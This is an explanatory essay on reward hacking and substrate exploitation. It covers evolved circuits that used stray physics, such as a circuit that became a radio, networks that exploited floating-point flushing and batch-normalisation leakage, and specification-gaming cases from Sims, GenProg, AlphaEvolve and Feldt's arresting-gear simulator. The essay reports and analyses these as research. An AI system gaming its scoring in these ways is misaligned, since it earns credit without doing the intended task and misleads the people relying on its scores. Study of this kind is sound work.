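Ten of Layzell's 20 runs succeeded, producing at least 100 millivolts at a frequency within 1% of the target. Bird and Layzell describe these as the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequencies. When the experimenters replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. The same kind of swap had barely affected the NOT gate. This makes sense because a NOT gate's output only has to be clearly high or low, while an oscillator's score depends on exact timing.

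Bird and Layzell couldn't say what set the timing. They probed a typical circuit and ruled out beats between two faster oscillations, which had produced the slow wave in an oscillator that Thompson evolved earlier in simulation. They then simulated the circuit with all the stray capacitance they expected the real one to have, and it didn't oscillate. As with the failed copies of the tone circuit, the model may have been inaccurate. They thought the board's switches were almost certainly important, but they could probe only the switches' terminals and not the circuitry inside.

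### The evolved radio

Some circuits in the oscillator experiment scored well but weren't oscillating stably. Their output on the oscilloscope was only 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs.

The reward for amplitude explains how the search could produce a circuit that picked up radio signals. It favoured circuits that amplified anything, including noise, and a sensitive amplifier in a room full of computers picks up their radio emissions. The frequency converter responded to any signal above 10 millivolts, so a radio signal that happened to stay steady for the 2 milliseconds of the measurement also raised the circuit's frequency score. Layzell had prevented mains hum from raising that score, but the scoring method could not distinguish other signals in the room from the circuit's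 own oscillation.

To receive radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the printed circuit board served as the aerial. They led to an open programmable switch, which served as the input even though an open switch is supposed to act as a gap in the circuit. Its resistance was at least 100 megaohms, so it drew almost no current.

The evidence for such a sensitive input is good. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the board, stayed high while it was there, and fell if the person was earthed. An ordinary low-resistance input wouldn't respond to the small charge on a person's body. The evidence about the source of the signal is less direct, because a hand test can't show where a radio wave comes from. Bird and Layzell hedge their claim that the circuits amplified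 radio signals with the word "seems", and they don't describe switching off the PCs or shielding the board to see whether the output disappeared.

The radio is a clearer case of reward hacking than the tone circuit, because Layzell wanted a circuit that generated its own wave and this one got its score by amplifying a wave from another source. It also depended on its surroundings in a way the transistor diagram doesn't show, since the diagram has no aerial and an open switch appears there as no connection.

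### A soldering iron and the order of the switches

Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive mains filtering. Bird and Layzell inferred that unplugging the iron sent a tiny disturbance through the supply, and that the circuits were sensitive to it.

When the experimenters loaded the same settings onto the board again, the circuit oscillated whether the iron was on or off. But it failed to oscillate if they set the switches in a different order, even though the final connections were identical. They suggested that the circuit depended on some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that arose only if the switches closed in a particular order.

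This would account for both observations. Suppose the circuit could settle into either of two states, oscillating or silent. The usual loading order would leave it oscillating, a jolt from the supply could silence it, and reloading would start it again. But nobody measured the charge or found out where it was, so the experimenters had no way to remove or replace it comparable to unplugging the oscilloscope and simulating it as a single resistance.

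The software that loaded each candidate determined the order of the switches. That order was in neither the circuit diagram nor the string of bits that the search was evolving. As long as the software always used the same order, the search did not select against circuits that needed it. These observations show that the circuits depended on the order, but not that the dependence ever improved a score.

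### Pask's ear, and sensors that nobody specified

Although the radio failed as an oscillator, Bird and Layzell found it notable because the search had produced a sensor for something no one had intended to detect. They knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sensor this way, an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.

Pask put small platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a limited supply of current. Threads of iron tended to form between electrodes where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the solution, so it attracted more current, while threads that carried none dissolved back into the acidic solution. Some electrodes drove output devices. When Pask liked what the system did, he rewarded it with more current, which allowed more threads to grow, but he didn't specify what form the threads should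 take.

The threads were also sensitive to temperature, vibration, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution. If a structure happened to respond to one of these in a way that brought it more current, it could grow. Pask trained a system to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one in about half a day. He grew another that detected magnetism and another that responded to differences in acidity.

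According to Bird and Layzell, a device can develop a new sensor like this only if it is in the physical world, its parts have no fixed jobs, and those parts respond to many kinds of stimulus. They argue that an ordinary simulation can't do the same, because its programmer has to decide in advance which stimuli exist and how each one affects the sensors. For example, a simulated transistor doesn't pick up radio unless someone has programmed radio into the simulation.

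The argument is convincing for signals from outside the experiment. A search in simulation can still use the simulator's bugs, but those come from the program, whereas the evolved radio picked up a signal that Layzell hadn't put into the experiment.

### Tones in a liquid-crystal display

Evolution might be able to use unplanned properties of materials other than silicon. In *Evolution in Materio*, Simon Harding, Julian Miller and Edward Rietman describe an attempt to evolve a tone discriminator in a liquid-crystal display. Liquid crystals are fluids whose molecules tend to line up with one another, and a display works by using voltages to change that alignment.

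The experimenters took the glass sandwich out of a standard display and laid it on a board with 64 contacts. Switches could connect each contact to the incoming tone, the measuring equipment, 0 volts or one of five steady voltages between −10 and +10 volts. The search set the connections and voltages. It used 40 candidates and ran for up to 100 generations of about a minute each.

The tones were 100 Hz and 5 kHz, in quarter-second bursts. The output was meant to stay below 0.1 volts for the low tone and above it for the high one, and the score was the percentage of samples on the correct side. Some attempts failed. The best-documented circuit's output was unstable but on the correct side most of the time for both tones.

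Harding and colleagues assume that the display acted as a network of resistors and capacitors. They think the switches are unlikely to be responsible because their capacitance, about 20 picofarads, seems too small to affect such low frequencies. But the small capacitance doesn't rule out the switches by itself, because the discharge time also depends on the resistance. Discharging 20 picofarads through the 4,700-ohm resistor that protects each contact takes about 0.1 microseconds, roughly a thousandth of the length of a 5 kHz pulse, which supports their view. But charge can also leak away through a much larger resistance. Through 100 megaohms, the minimum for the open switch in Layzell's radio, discharging would take about 2 milliseconds, easily long enough to matter.

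A successful configuration no longer worked when the experimenters reloaded it, but the behaviour came back if they let the population that contained it evolve for another two or three generations. They couldn't tell whether the instability came from the liquid crystal or from other equipment, and they say more work is needed to prove that the crystal was responsible for the result. One test would be to replace the display with a network of ordinary resistors and capacitors and run the same search. If that did equally well, explaining the result would not require the physics of liquid crystals.

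### Repetitions on modern chips

Experiments like Thompson's became much harder after Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, the FPGAs he had used. Xilinx had published what every bit of their settings file did, but manufacturers kept this secret for later FPGAs. The experiments became easier again after independent engineers worked out the file format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA, and demonstrated it in 2015.

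Derek Whitley, Jason Yoder and Nicklas Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used this chip to evolve circuits without a clock. They first measured how much individual chips differ. They designed an oscillator by hand, a chain of logic blocks that trigger one another in turn, and loaded it onto four iCE40 chips at room temperature. It ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz, about 6% faster on the fastest chip than on the slowest.

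They then evolved a much slower oscillator on a block of 96 cells. A microcontroller counted how many times the output rose through 2 volts in one second. The score was 1 / |f − n|, where f is the target number of pulses and n is the count, so a circuit off by one pulse scored four times as much as one off by four. The best circuit reached the maximum score within 100 generations.

On an oscilloscope, the output stayed high with dips at irregular intervals, so it didn't look much like an oscillation. The microcontroller counted a pulse each time the voltage recovered. The frequency also wandered by as much as 100 Hz from the target. The score depended only on the number of upward crossings in one second, so it didn't penalise uneven spacing. Whitley and colleagues suggest that the short measurement, the steep scoring formula or the small transistors of modern chips might explain the instability.

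The circuit gave no measurable output on two other iCE40 chips and produced a stronger signal on a third, at about 30 kHz (± 5 kHz). On the original chip, heating to about 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, until the output dropped to 0 volts. Normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the chip gave no output for several minutes, then worked normally as it warmed up.

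These failures are far more severe than the 6% spread of the hand-made oscillator. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the hand-made circuit ran at the natural speed of its gates, while the evolved one had to produce a specific, much lower number of pulses. The failures also come from a single evolved circuit that was unstable even on its own chip. Thompson's tone circuit degraded much less when it was moved to another part of its chip, so the iCE40 result doesn't show how badly evolved circuits transfer in general. Whitley and colleagues didn't identify the physical cause and say more work is needed to explain the effects.

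A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) described mapping the layout of Thompson's old chip onto an iCE40 and evolving a circuit for the same tone-discrimination task. The set-up could load and test new circuits more than 130 times as fast as previous approaches. This removes one of the main practical obstacles to repeating the experiment many times, which would show how often evolution finds a chip-dependent solution rather than a portable one. Others can run similar experiments with *BitstreamEvolution*, an open-source toolkit for the iCE40 that includes ready-made scores for pulse count and output variation.

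Some recent work with evolution and FPGAs lets the search exploit much less of the chip's physics. *Neuroevolving Electronic Dynamical Networks* (Whitley, 2024) uses an FPGA to test evolving neural networks quickly, but the chip calculates each neuron's state digitally, with 16-bit numbers and a 256-entry table for one of the functions. Evolution changes the network, which runs on a conventionally designed circuit. As long as that circuit works correctly, stray capacitance shouldn't affect the score, although the rounding and the table still can.

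Other researchers test candidates only in simulation. *SPECS* (2026), which presents a method for evolving the layout and component values of analogue circuits, belongs to this line of work. A circuit evolved this way can't come to rely on an oscilloscope or a neighbour's PC, but it can rely on the simulator's simplifications. For example, Layzell noted in 1998 that most simulations assumed a current gain of 350 for the BC109, a common transistor, while real ones ranged from 200 to 800. A circuit that depends on a gain of 350 may work excellently in simulation but fail with most real BC109s.

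## Can a neural network on a digital computer exploit its implementation?

A neural network on a digital computer can exploit its implementation, at least through the software. OpenAI trained a network that gained accuracy because a software library replaced tiny numbers with zero, and other networks have raised their training scores by exploiting how a program divided images among processors. Unlike Thompson's tone circuit, none of these networks used the physics of the chip, and there are good reasons to think that doing so would be hard.

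### The case for "no"

The processors that run neural networks follow the digital design rules that Thompson's circuit broke, so small changes in voltage or temperature don't alter the result of an addition. A physical effect that never changes a bit can't change the network's score, so training can't select for it.

Trained networks also move easily between machines. Developers often train a network on one kind of processor and run the same weights on another, which would work badly if the network relied on quirks of the original hardware. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a small language model in the usual 32-bit number format (FP32) and in two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, which round much more coarsely. On problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition, the model scored 51.5 in FP32, 50.6 in FP16 and 50.4 in BF16. On a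 harder competition from 2024, it scored 22.3, 20.1 and 22.6. When the model could write longer answers, the scores were again close, and no format was best on every test. Many individual answers could have changed without moving these averages much, but the model's overall ability didn't depend on one way of rounding.

The usual training method, backpropagation, provides another reason. It uses the network's equations to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. Those equations leave out rounding effects, so the calculation can't guide training towards exploiting them.

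However, digital design only guarantees that a chip carries out its instructions correctly, and those instructions may differ from the equations that describe the network. Programmers have to pick a number format, group training examples into batches and decide what to do at the edge of an image, and a network can learn to use the side effects of those decisions.

### A linear network that computes a nonlinear function

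Most neural networks alternate linear layers, which take weighted sums of their inputs, with simple nonlinear functions, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In exact arithmetic, a deep network without the nonlinear functions can compute only what a single linear layer can. For example, three layers with weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ compute W₃(W₂(W₁x)), which equals (W₃W₂W₁)x. The function f that the network computes is also linear, so f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

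Computers don't quite follow this algebra near zero. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The smallest positive number it can hold in normal form is 2⁻¹²⁶, about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸. The next number up is 2⁻¹⁴⁹ larger, so the gap between zero and the smallest normal number is about 8 million times as wide as the gap just above it. Some systems fill the wide gap with "denormal" numbers, which have fewer significant digits. Others replace any result that falls in the gap with zero, which engineers call flushing to zero.

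Suppose a program multiplies x by 10⁻²⁰, 10⁻¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10¹⁹ in turn. On paper, it returns x. On a system that flushes to zero, it does this:

| After multiplying by | x = 10 | x = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 10⁻¹⁹ | 0 (10⁻³⁸ is too small) | 2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| 10²⁰ | 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10¹⁹ | 0 | 20 |

So f(10) + f(10) = 0 but f(20) = 20, which means f isn't linear. It returns 0 for any x between about −11.75 and 11.75, and leaves other inputs almost unchanged. If the system keeps denormal numbers, it can store 10⁻³⁸ to about seven digits, and f returns both 10 and 20 nearly unchanged. The four multipliers are the same either way, so the difference comes entirely from how the system handles denormal numbers. A network could use this nonlinearity to compute functions that no linear function can match, such as x − f(x), which equals x for small inputs and roughly 0 for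 large ones.

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a test of this idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The network has no nonlinear functions. It passes an image's 784 pixel values through two layers of 512 units and produces ten scores, one per digit. The code divides the first layer's output and the later layers' biases (the constants they add) by 2¹²⁵, then multiplies the final scores by 2¹²⁵, so the scaling cancels out in exact arithmetic.

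In 32-bit arithmetic, the scaling turns a value of 1 into 2⁻¹²⁵, which is twice the smallest normal number, and puts anything between −½ and ½ in the gap around zero. TensorFlow, the software library used in the experiment, flushes results in this gap to zero in its own operations, but the separate routine that multiplies matrices keeps them. A unit in the first layer therefore outputs zero unless its weighted sum, including the bias, has an absolute value of at least ½.

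Backpropagation doesn't account for this because the software that calculates slopes uses the same constant slope for "divide by 2¹²⁵" at every input, even when the computer rounds the result to zero. OpenAI therefore used evolution strategies, which make small random changes to the weights, run the altered networks, and move the weights towards the changes that scored well. Like Thompson's search, this method uses only the scores of the networks' actual outputs.

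Trained with backpropagation, the linear network classified 94% of the training images and 92% of the test images correctly. Trained with evolution strategies, using values small enough for flushing to matter, it got more than 99% and 96.7%. Evolution strategies might have found a somewhat better linear function, but that probably explains only part of the gap, because linear classifiers do fairly poorly on MNIST however they're trained. A more direct test would be to run the evolved weights on a system that keeps denormal numbers and see whether the accuracy falls, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

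The experimenters also helped the search by placing the network's values next to the threshold. Ordinary networks rarely work with numbers near 10⁻³⁸. In FP16 the threshold is much higher, about 0.00006, and small gradients (the slopes that backpropagation calculates) often fall below it. Qi and colleagues describe the usual remedy of multiplying the error by a large factor before backpropagation and dividing the gradients by it afterwards. Engineers do this because gradient underflow normally loses information that training needs.

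Ordinary rounding can also provide the nonlinearity, even when the system keeps denormal numbers instead of flushing them to zero. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that networks with no nonlinear functions between their layers can exactly compute any function of floating-point inputs between −1 and 1, with its outputs rounded to floating-point numbers. In exact arithmetic, the same networks could only multiply their inputs by constants and add them up. The theorem covers FP16, BF16 and FP32. It proves that suitable weights exist, but not that any practical training method would find them.

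### Batches that give away the answer

In ordinary training, networks have more often exploited the way a program groups its data. Many image networks use batch normalisation. During training, the program processes images in batches, and for each internal feature it subtracts the batch's mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation. This keeps the numbers in a convenient range, but it also makes the output for each image depend slightly on the other images in the batch. After training, the program normally switches to fixed averages, so an image's output no longer depends on its batch.

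*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) repeats an experiment in which the other images in a batch reveal information about an image's label. The experimenters trained an image classifier in batches of 32 that always contained two images from each of 16 classes, so each image shared its label with exactly one of the other 31. The trained network made good predictions on new images when the experimenters grouped them the same way. With the same weights, it did much worse on random batches, and also when the program used fixed averages.

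This is good evidence of exploitation, because only the grouping changed between those tests and the network had learned under a grouping that made its training task easier. Normalising over groups of 16 images in which no two share a label fixes the problem.

Nobody would normally build batches like that, but He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, ran into a similar problem by accident. Their method, MoCo, trains a network on images without labels. The program takes two random crops of each image. One encoder network turns the first crop into a list of numbers called the query, and a second encoder turns the other crop into a key. The task is to pick out the key that came from the same image as the query, from a list of keys that mostly came from other images. The training error for a query q is:

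L = −log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ]

Here k₊ is the matching key, the sum runs over every key on the list, the dot product q·k measures how similar a query and a key are, and τ is a constant (0.07 in their experiments). The error is low if the query is much more similar to its match than to the other keys. The formula rewards any kind of similarity, but the researchers wanted the similarity to come from the content of the images, because a network that learns to recognise content is useful for other tasks.

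The program split each batch of 256 images among eight GPUs, and each GPU normalised its own 32 images separately. Without a precaution, both crops of an image, the query and its matching key, went to the same GPU, along with crops of the same 31 other images. The query and matching key were therefore normalised with similar statistics, while the wrong keys came from earlier batches and had been normalised with different ones. He and colleagues suggest that the statistics acted as a "signature" showing which GPU's group the matching key was in.

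When they trained the network this way, its accuracy on the matching task quickly rose above 99.9%, while its accuracy on a separate image-recognition test soon fell. They fixed this by shuffling the images among the GPUs before computing the keys and restoring the original order afterwards. They didn't shuffle the queries, so a query and its match got their statistics from different groups of images. A variant that always took its matching keys from earlier batches avoided the problem without shuffling.

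The researchers say only that leakage is "possibly" the cause, and they didn't trace how the network represented the signature. Still, the shuffle stopped the matching score from rising so misleadingly, and it did so by changing which images share a GPU, without changing the network's layers, the images or the error formula. How a program divides its work among GPUs is part of the substrate, so this counts as substrate exploitation. It is also reward hacking, because the network got a nearly perfect score on the task without learning what it was meant to learn.

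Backpropagation could find this route because the equations it differentiates include the normalisation formula, which depends on the other images. The usual description of an image network, in which one image goes in and one answer comes out, omits that dependence. Backpropagation does have trouble with effects outside its equations, as argued in the case for "no", but those equations can include effects that the designers overlooked.

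Leakage of this kind can depend on how many images each GPU handles. Mask R-CNN, a network that finds objects, examines many candidate regions in each image. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* tested it with batch normalisation in the part that judges these regions. With one image per GPU, all the regions in a batch came from the same image and carried information about one another. A network trained this way scored 30.7 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection when it used fixed averages after training. Training with two images per GPU raised the score to 40.1. Shuffling the regions among the GPUs raised it to 41.7, even with one image per GPU. Using statistics from all the GPUs together also gave 41.7.

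### Zeros at the edge of an image

A convolutional network, the standard kind for images before about 2020, slides small filters across the picture. A 3 × 3 filter takes a weighted sum of nine neighbouring values, using the same weights everywhere. In theory, it responds the same way to an object wherever the object appears, and its response contains no information about the object's position. At the edge of the image, though, part of the filter extends beyond it. Programmers usually add a border of zeros there, known as zero padding, mainly to keep each layer's output the same size as its input.

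The padding marks the edges because a filter can respond to the abrupt change from picture to zeros. Each layer combines neighbouring values, so later layers can carry that response towards the middle.

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether networks trained to classify images contain position information. They froze the weights of two networks, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and trained a small extra layer to read the networks' internal values. For every image, this layer had to produce the same picture, a gradient from left to right. It could do this only if the internal values showed where each part of the image was.

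The output from VGG16 had a correlation of 0.74 with the correct gradient, and the output from ResNet had a correlation of 0.93. The extra layer applied directly to the image had a correlation of only 0.01. ResNet's correlation rose to 0.99 on plain black or white images, which contain no objects to indicate position. In VGG16, the first group of layers gave a correlation of 0.10 and the last gave 0.66, as expected if the information spreads inwards from the edges.

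When the experimenters removed the padding from the trained VGG16, its correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. Adding a border two zeros wide to the small layer raised its correlation from 0.01 to 0.40. Padding therefore accounts for much of the signal, but not for the 0.38 that remained without it. A larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), drew the stronger conclusion that networks without padding can't encode position. It also found that position information helps with some tasks and hurts with others.

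These results show that position information is present. To test whether it is useful, Islam and colleagues trained VGG networks from scratch, with and without padding, on tasks where position matters. On one test of finding the most eye-catching object in a picture, the network with padding scored 0.78 and the one without scored 0.36. In labelling each pixel by the type of object it belonged to, they scored 23.1% and 12.3%. Position information may not explain the whole difference, because removing the padding also shrinks the output of each layer and gives the network less to work with near the edges. But training on these tasks also strengthened the position signal. The correlation with the left-to-right gradient was 0.98 in the network trained to label pixels, against 0.74 in the one trained to classify whole images, so it looks as though training developed the signal because it helped.

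Whether this is substrate exploitation depends on what the design-level description includes. If it includes the padding, a faithful copy of the network will behave the same way on any computer, so the network isn't exploiting the substrate. If the description is only that the network applies the same filters everywhere, the padding is an implementation detail that the network uses. The MoCo case doesn't have this ambiguity, because hardly anyone would include the assignment of images to GPUs in a network's design.

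### Two programs running the same language model

Research on how the implementation affects training is most active in reinforcement learning for language models. The model generates several responses to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in responses with above-average scores more likely. For speed, most laboratories generate the responses with one program, the sampler (such as vLLM), and use another, the trainer, to recalculate each token's probability and update the weights.

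Both programs load the same weights, but they don't assign exactly the same probabilities, largely because they round differently. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) attributes the differences to the programs' numerical precision, where they convert between number formats, their low-level routines, and the order in which they add numbers. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks the model selects.

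Most of the differences are small, but large differences in a few tokens can disrupt training. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that, while its model was being trained, the sampler sometimes gave a token a probability above 0.4 while the trainer gave it as little as 0.01. The probabilities for other tokens in the same response typically differed by about 0.001. When training collapsed, the cause was often a mismatch in just one or a few tokens.

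The mismatch makes each training update slightly wrong. The standard method averages the reward multiplied by the gradient of log p, where p is the trainer's distribution. This gives the right direction if the responses come from p, but they come from the sampler's distribution, q.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether this mismatch harms training. It introduces VeXact, a sampler that gives bit-for-bit the same probabilities as the trainer, and compares it with vLLM on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. With vLLM, training went well at first, but after step 280 the average reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on held-out mathematics problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached an average reward of 0.753 and a held-out score of 0.534.

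The mismatch therefore does damage, but that alone doesn't amount to exploitation. However, in one version of the experiment, the trainer used the sampler's probabilities for the old model and its own for the updated one. The researchers argue that the optimiser in this version "exploits numerical artifacts" in the trainer's calculation, so that updates that look good in that calculation don't improve the text the sampler generates.

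To check this, they recalculated the probabilities of earlier tokens after each update. Tokens from better-than-average responses should have become more likely, and tokens from worse ones less likely. During the first ten steps of training a smaller model, 17.3% of the tokens moved the wrong way, compared with none under VeXact. That's good evidence that updates don't carry over properly from one program to the other, but ordinary rounding differences could produce the same result without the optimiser exploiting an artefact. The reward also fell, whereas a network that exploits its substrate scores higher because of it. An optimiser might still use an artefact to improve the trainer's own error measure, but showing that would require identifying the artefact and testing whether the gain disappears without it.

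Other research explains the collapses without assuming exploitation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Precision* that the mismatch grew during training and that smaller updates limited it. They suggest that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where the model amplifies small numerical differences. Longer responses may also explain part of the growth, because their measure adds up the differences over a whole response, and the average length had risen from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000.

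Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of mismatch. For a token y, they write the total difference as:

log p_new(y) − log q(y) = [log p_new(y) − log p_old(y)] + [log p_old(y) − log q(y)]

Here p_old is what the trainer would calculate with the sampler's current weights. The first bracket is the lag that builds up when the trainer has updated its weights but the sampler hasn't received them yet. The second is the numerical difference between the programs. In their experiments, the lag grew and fed back into later updates, while the numerical difference stayed roughly constant. If the model were learning to use the numerical difference, one might expect it to grow on the tokens where it helped. But their runs lasted only 40 steps, and the collapse Zhang and colleagues studied began around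 step 300.

The results of correcting the mismatch also suggest that training is sensitive to it. Li and colleagues trained a small model to solve number puzzles while the sampler used a very coarse 8-bit format. Without a correction, the model solved 26.4% of the test puzzles, compared with 46.5% when the sampler used BF16, because the coarse rounding distorted the updates. When the researchers subtracted the average bias that the sampler introduced at each point in the text, the model also solved 46.5%.

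Qi and colleagues reduced the rounding error by using FP16 in both programs instead of BF16, the usual format for training. BF16 has 7 fraction bits, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16 has 10, so the next number is about 1.0010. With FP16, the mismatch almost disappeared and training became more stable. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the precision wasn't enough to prevent collapse in their runs, so the remedy may not work everywhere. Finer rounding seems to help training or make little difference, and neither result suggests that the models had been benefiting from coarse rounding.

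These experiments show that training is very sensitive to small numerical differences, but they don't show that a language model has learned to exploit them. Qi and colleagues argue that the weights may end up better suited to the trainer's arithmetic than to the sampler's. If so, a finished model should earn higher rewards when the trainer's program generates its responses. Their comparison of three number formats doesn't test this, because they made it before starting their own reinforcement learning.

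## When does reward hacking work through an implementation flaw?

Reward hacking works through an implementation flaw when the computer awards a score that the written scoring rule, applied exactly, would not give. In many well-known cases, the computer instead correctly applied a rule that rewarded the wrong thing.

As before, F(D) is the score a design D gets on the real machine, and M(D) is the score its designers would calculate from their own description of the task. Let G(D) be the score D deserves for doing the job people had in mind. If all three use the same scale, then

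F(D) − G(D) = [M(D) − G(D)] + [F(D) − M(D)]

In reward hacking, the score the computer gives (F) is much higher than the score under the intended goal (G). If M − G accounts for the difference, where M is the score under the written rule, the designers wrote down the wrong goal, and you can tell from the rule alone why the trick scores well. Reward hacking works through an implementation flaw when F − M accounts for the difference. The rule then gives the trick a poor score, and you have to examine the program to find out why the computer gave it a good one.

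Usually one piece of code determines what a candidate does, perhaps by simulating a robot's walk, and another scores how well it did. The flaw can be in either. An error in the simulation or its arithmetic produces events that shouldn't have happened, even if the scoring code then scores them correctly. If the error is in the scoring code, correctly simulated events get the wrong score.

### Goals that were wrong on paper

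In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but according to Lehman and colleagues, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some somersaulting to travel further. A tall body gains speed as it falls, so the scoring rule and basic physics fully explain the result.

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, scores each version by the number of tests it passes. The tests for one sorting program checked that the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another project, the experimenters limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program uses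 no processor time.

The same thing happens with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores them. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns users about scores of the form "score − w × penalty", with a penalty for breaking a constraint. Suppose breaking the constraint adds 10 to the score and incurs a penalty of 1. If w is 5, a program that breaks it still gains 5 points, so the search will favour programs that do.

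*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler example from tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One problem asks how few triangles a network of points and lines can contain, given the proportion of possible lines that it has. Mathematicians already know the answer, which is a curve. Each network AlphaEvolve proposed gave one point on or above this curve. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, giving better scores to smaller areas.

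Parts of the true curve bulge upwards, however, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and the calculated area was smaller than the area under the true curve, which is impossible for a valid answer. The computer had applied the formula correctly, but the formula was wrong. When the researchers replaced the straight lines with a bound that holds for every network, the search converged on the known curve.

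Some cases are hard to classify. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The mistake is visible in the physicists' formula if the formula gives a low energy at zero distance, but not if the formula is sound and the code mishandles that distance. Lehman and colleagues don't say which happened. Explaining Layzell's evolved radio requires both his formula, which rewarded any strong, steady signal, and the physics of the board, which explains how the circuit picked one up.

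### Flaws in simulated worlds

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes on the cable that brings an aircraft to a stop when it lands on a carrier. Programs scored highly if they put little mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. The problem looked difficult, yet nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the simulator.

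The evolved controllers produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero, like a car's mileage counter passing its highest number. Zero force meant zero stress, so the controllers got perfect scores. Under the written rule, a force that large should have earned one of the worst possible scores.

Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but a standard floating-point number that grows too large becomes "infinity", not zero. Whole numbers typically roll over. For example, a 16-bit whole number can hold values from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to 65,535 gives 0. Perhaps the simulator converted the force to a whole number, but confirming that would require checking its code.

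Errors can also build up gradually. Sims' simulator calculated motion in short time steps, at first using Euler's method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step:

new position = old position + h × old velocity

new velocity = old velocity + h × old acceleration

Here h is the length of the step. The energy of a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring should stay constant, but these formulas multiply it by 1 + (2πnh)² at every step, where n is the number of bounces per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, after one second a weight that bounces once a second has about 4% too much energy, and one that bounces ten times a second has about 51 times as much as it should.

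Lehman and colleagues report that the method worked well for typical movements. But when Sims tried to evolve swimming, some creatures twitched small parts of their bodies very fast, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The spring example leaves out the muscles and drag of real swimming, but it does show why fast twitching would help. The explanation depends on h, which doesn't appear in the laws of physics the simulator was supposed to follow.

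Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a later simulator, which saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. During a long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected the collision, and the program then pushed them out with a strong upward force. This free energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. In the notation B(D, s), the design D also determined part of the substrate state s, so evolution could improve a robot's score by giving it a body that made the simulated physics less accurate.

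The flaw can even be in a competitor's program. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved neural network whose move encoding allowed very large coordinates, won many games by making a move extremely far away. Such a move wastes a turn under the rules of the game, but many opponents stored the board as a grid and enlarged it to include the distant square, so they ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. A square grid 100,000 cells wide has 10 billion cells, far more than an ordinary computer of the time could hold. The trick would not have worked against a program that stored only a list of the moves played.

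People can also identify a bug without being able to explain it. Researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q*bert that completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves. The platforms then started blinking instead of the game moving on to the next level, and the player kept gaining points. It eventually scored almost a million, compared with a previous record of about 24,000. Lehman and colleagues say the reason is unknown. The developers of another version of the game hadn't known about the bug.

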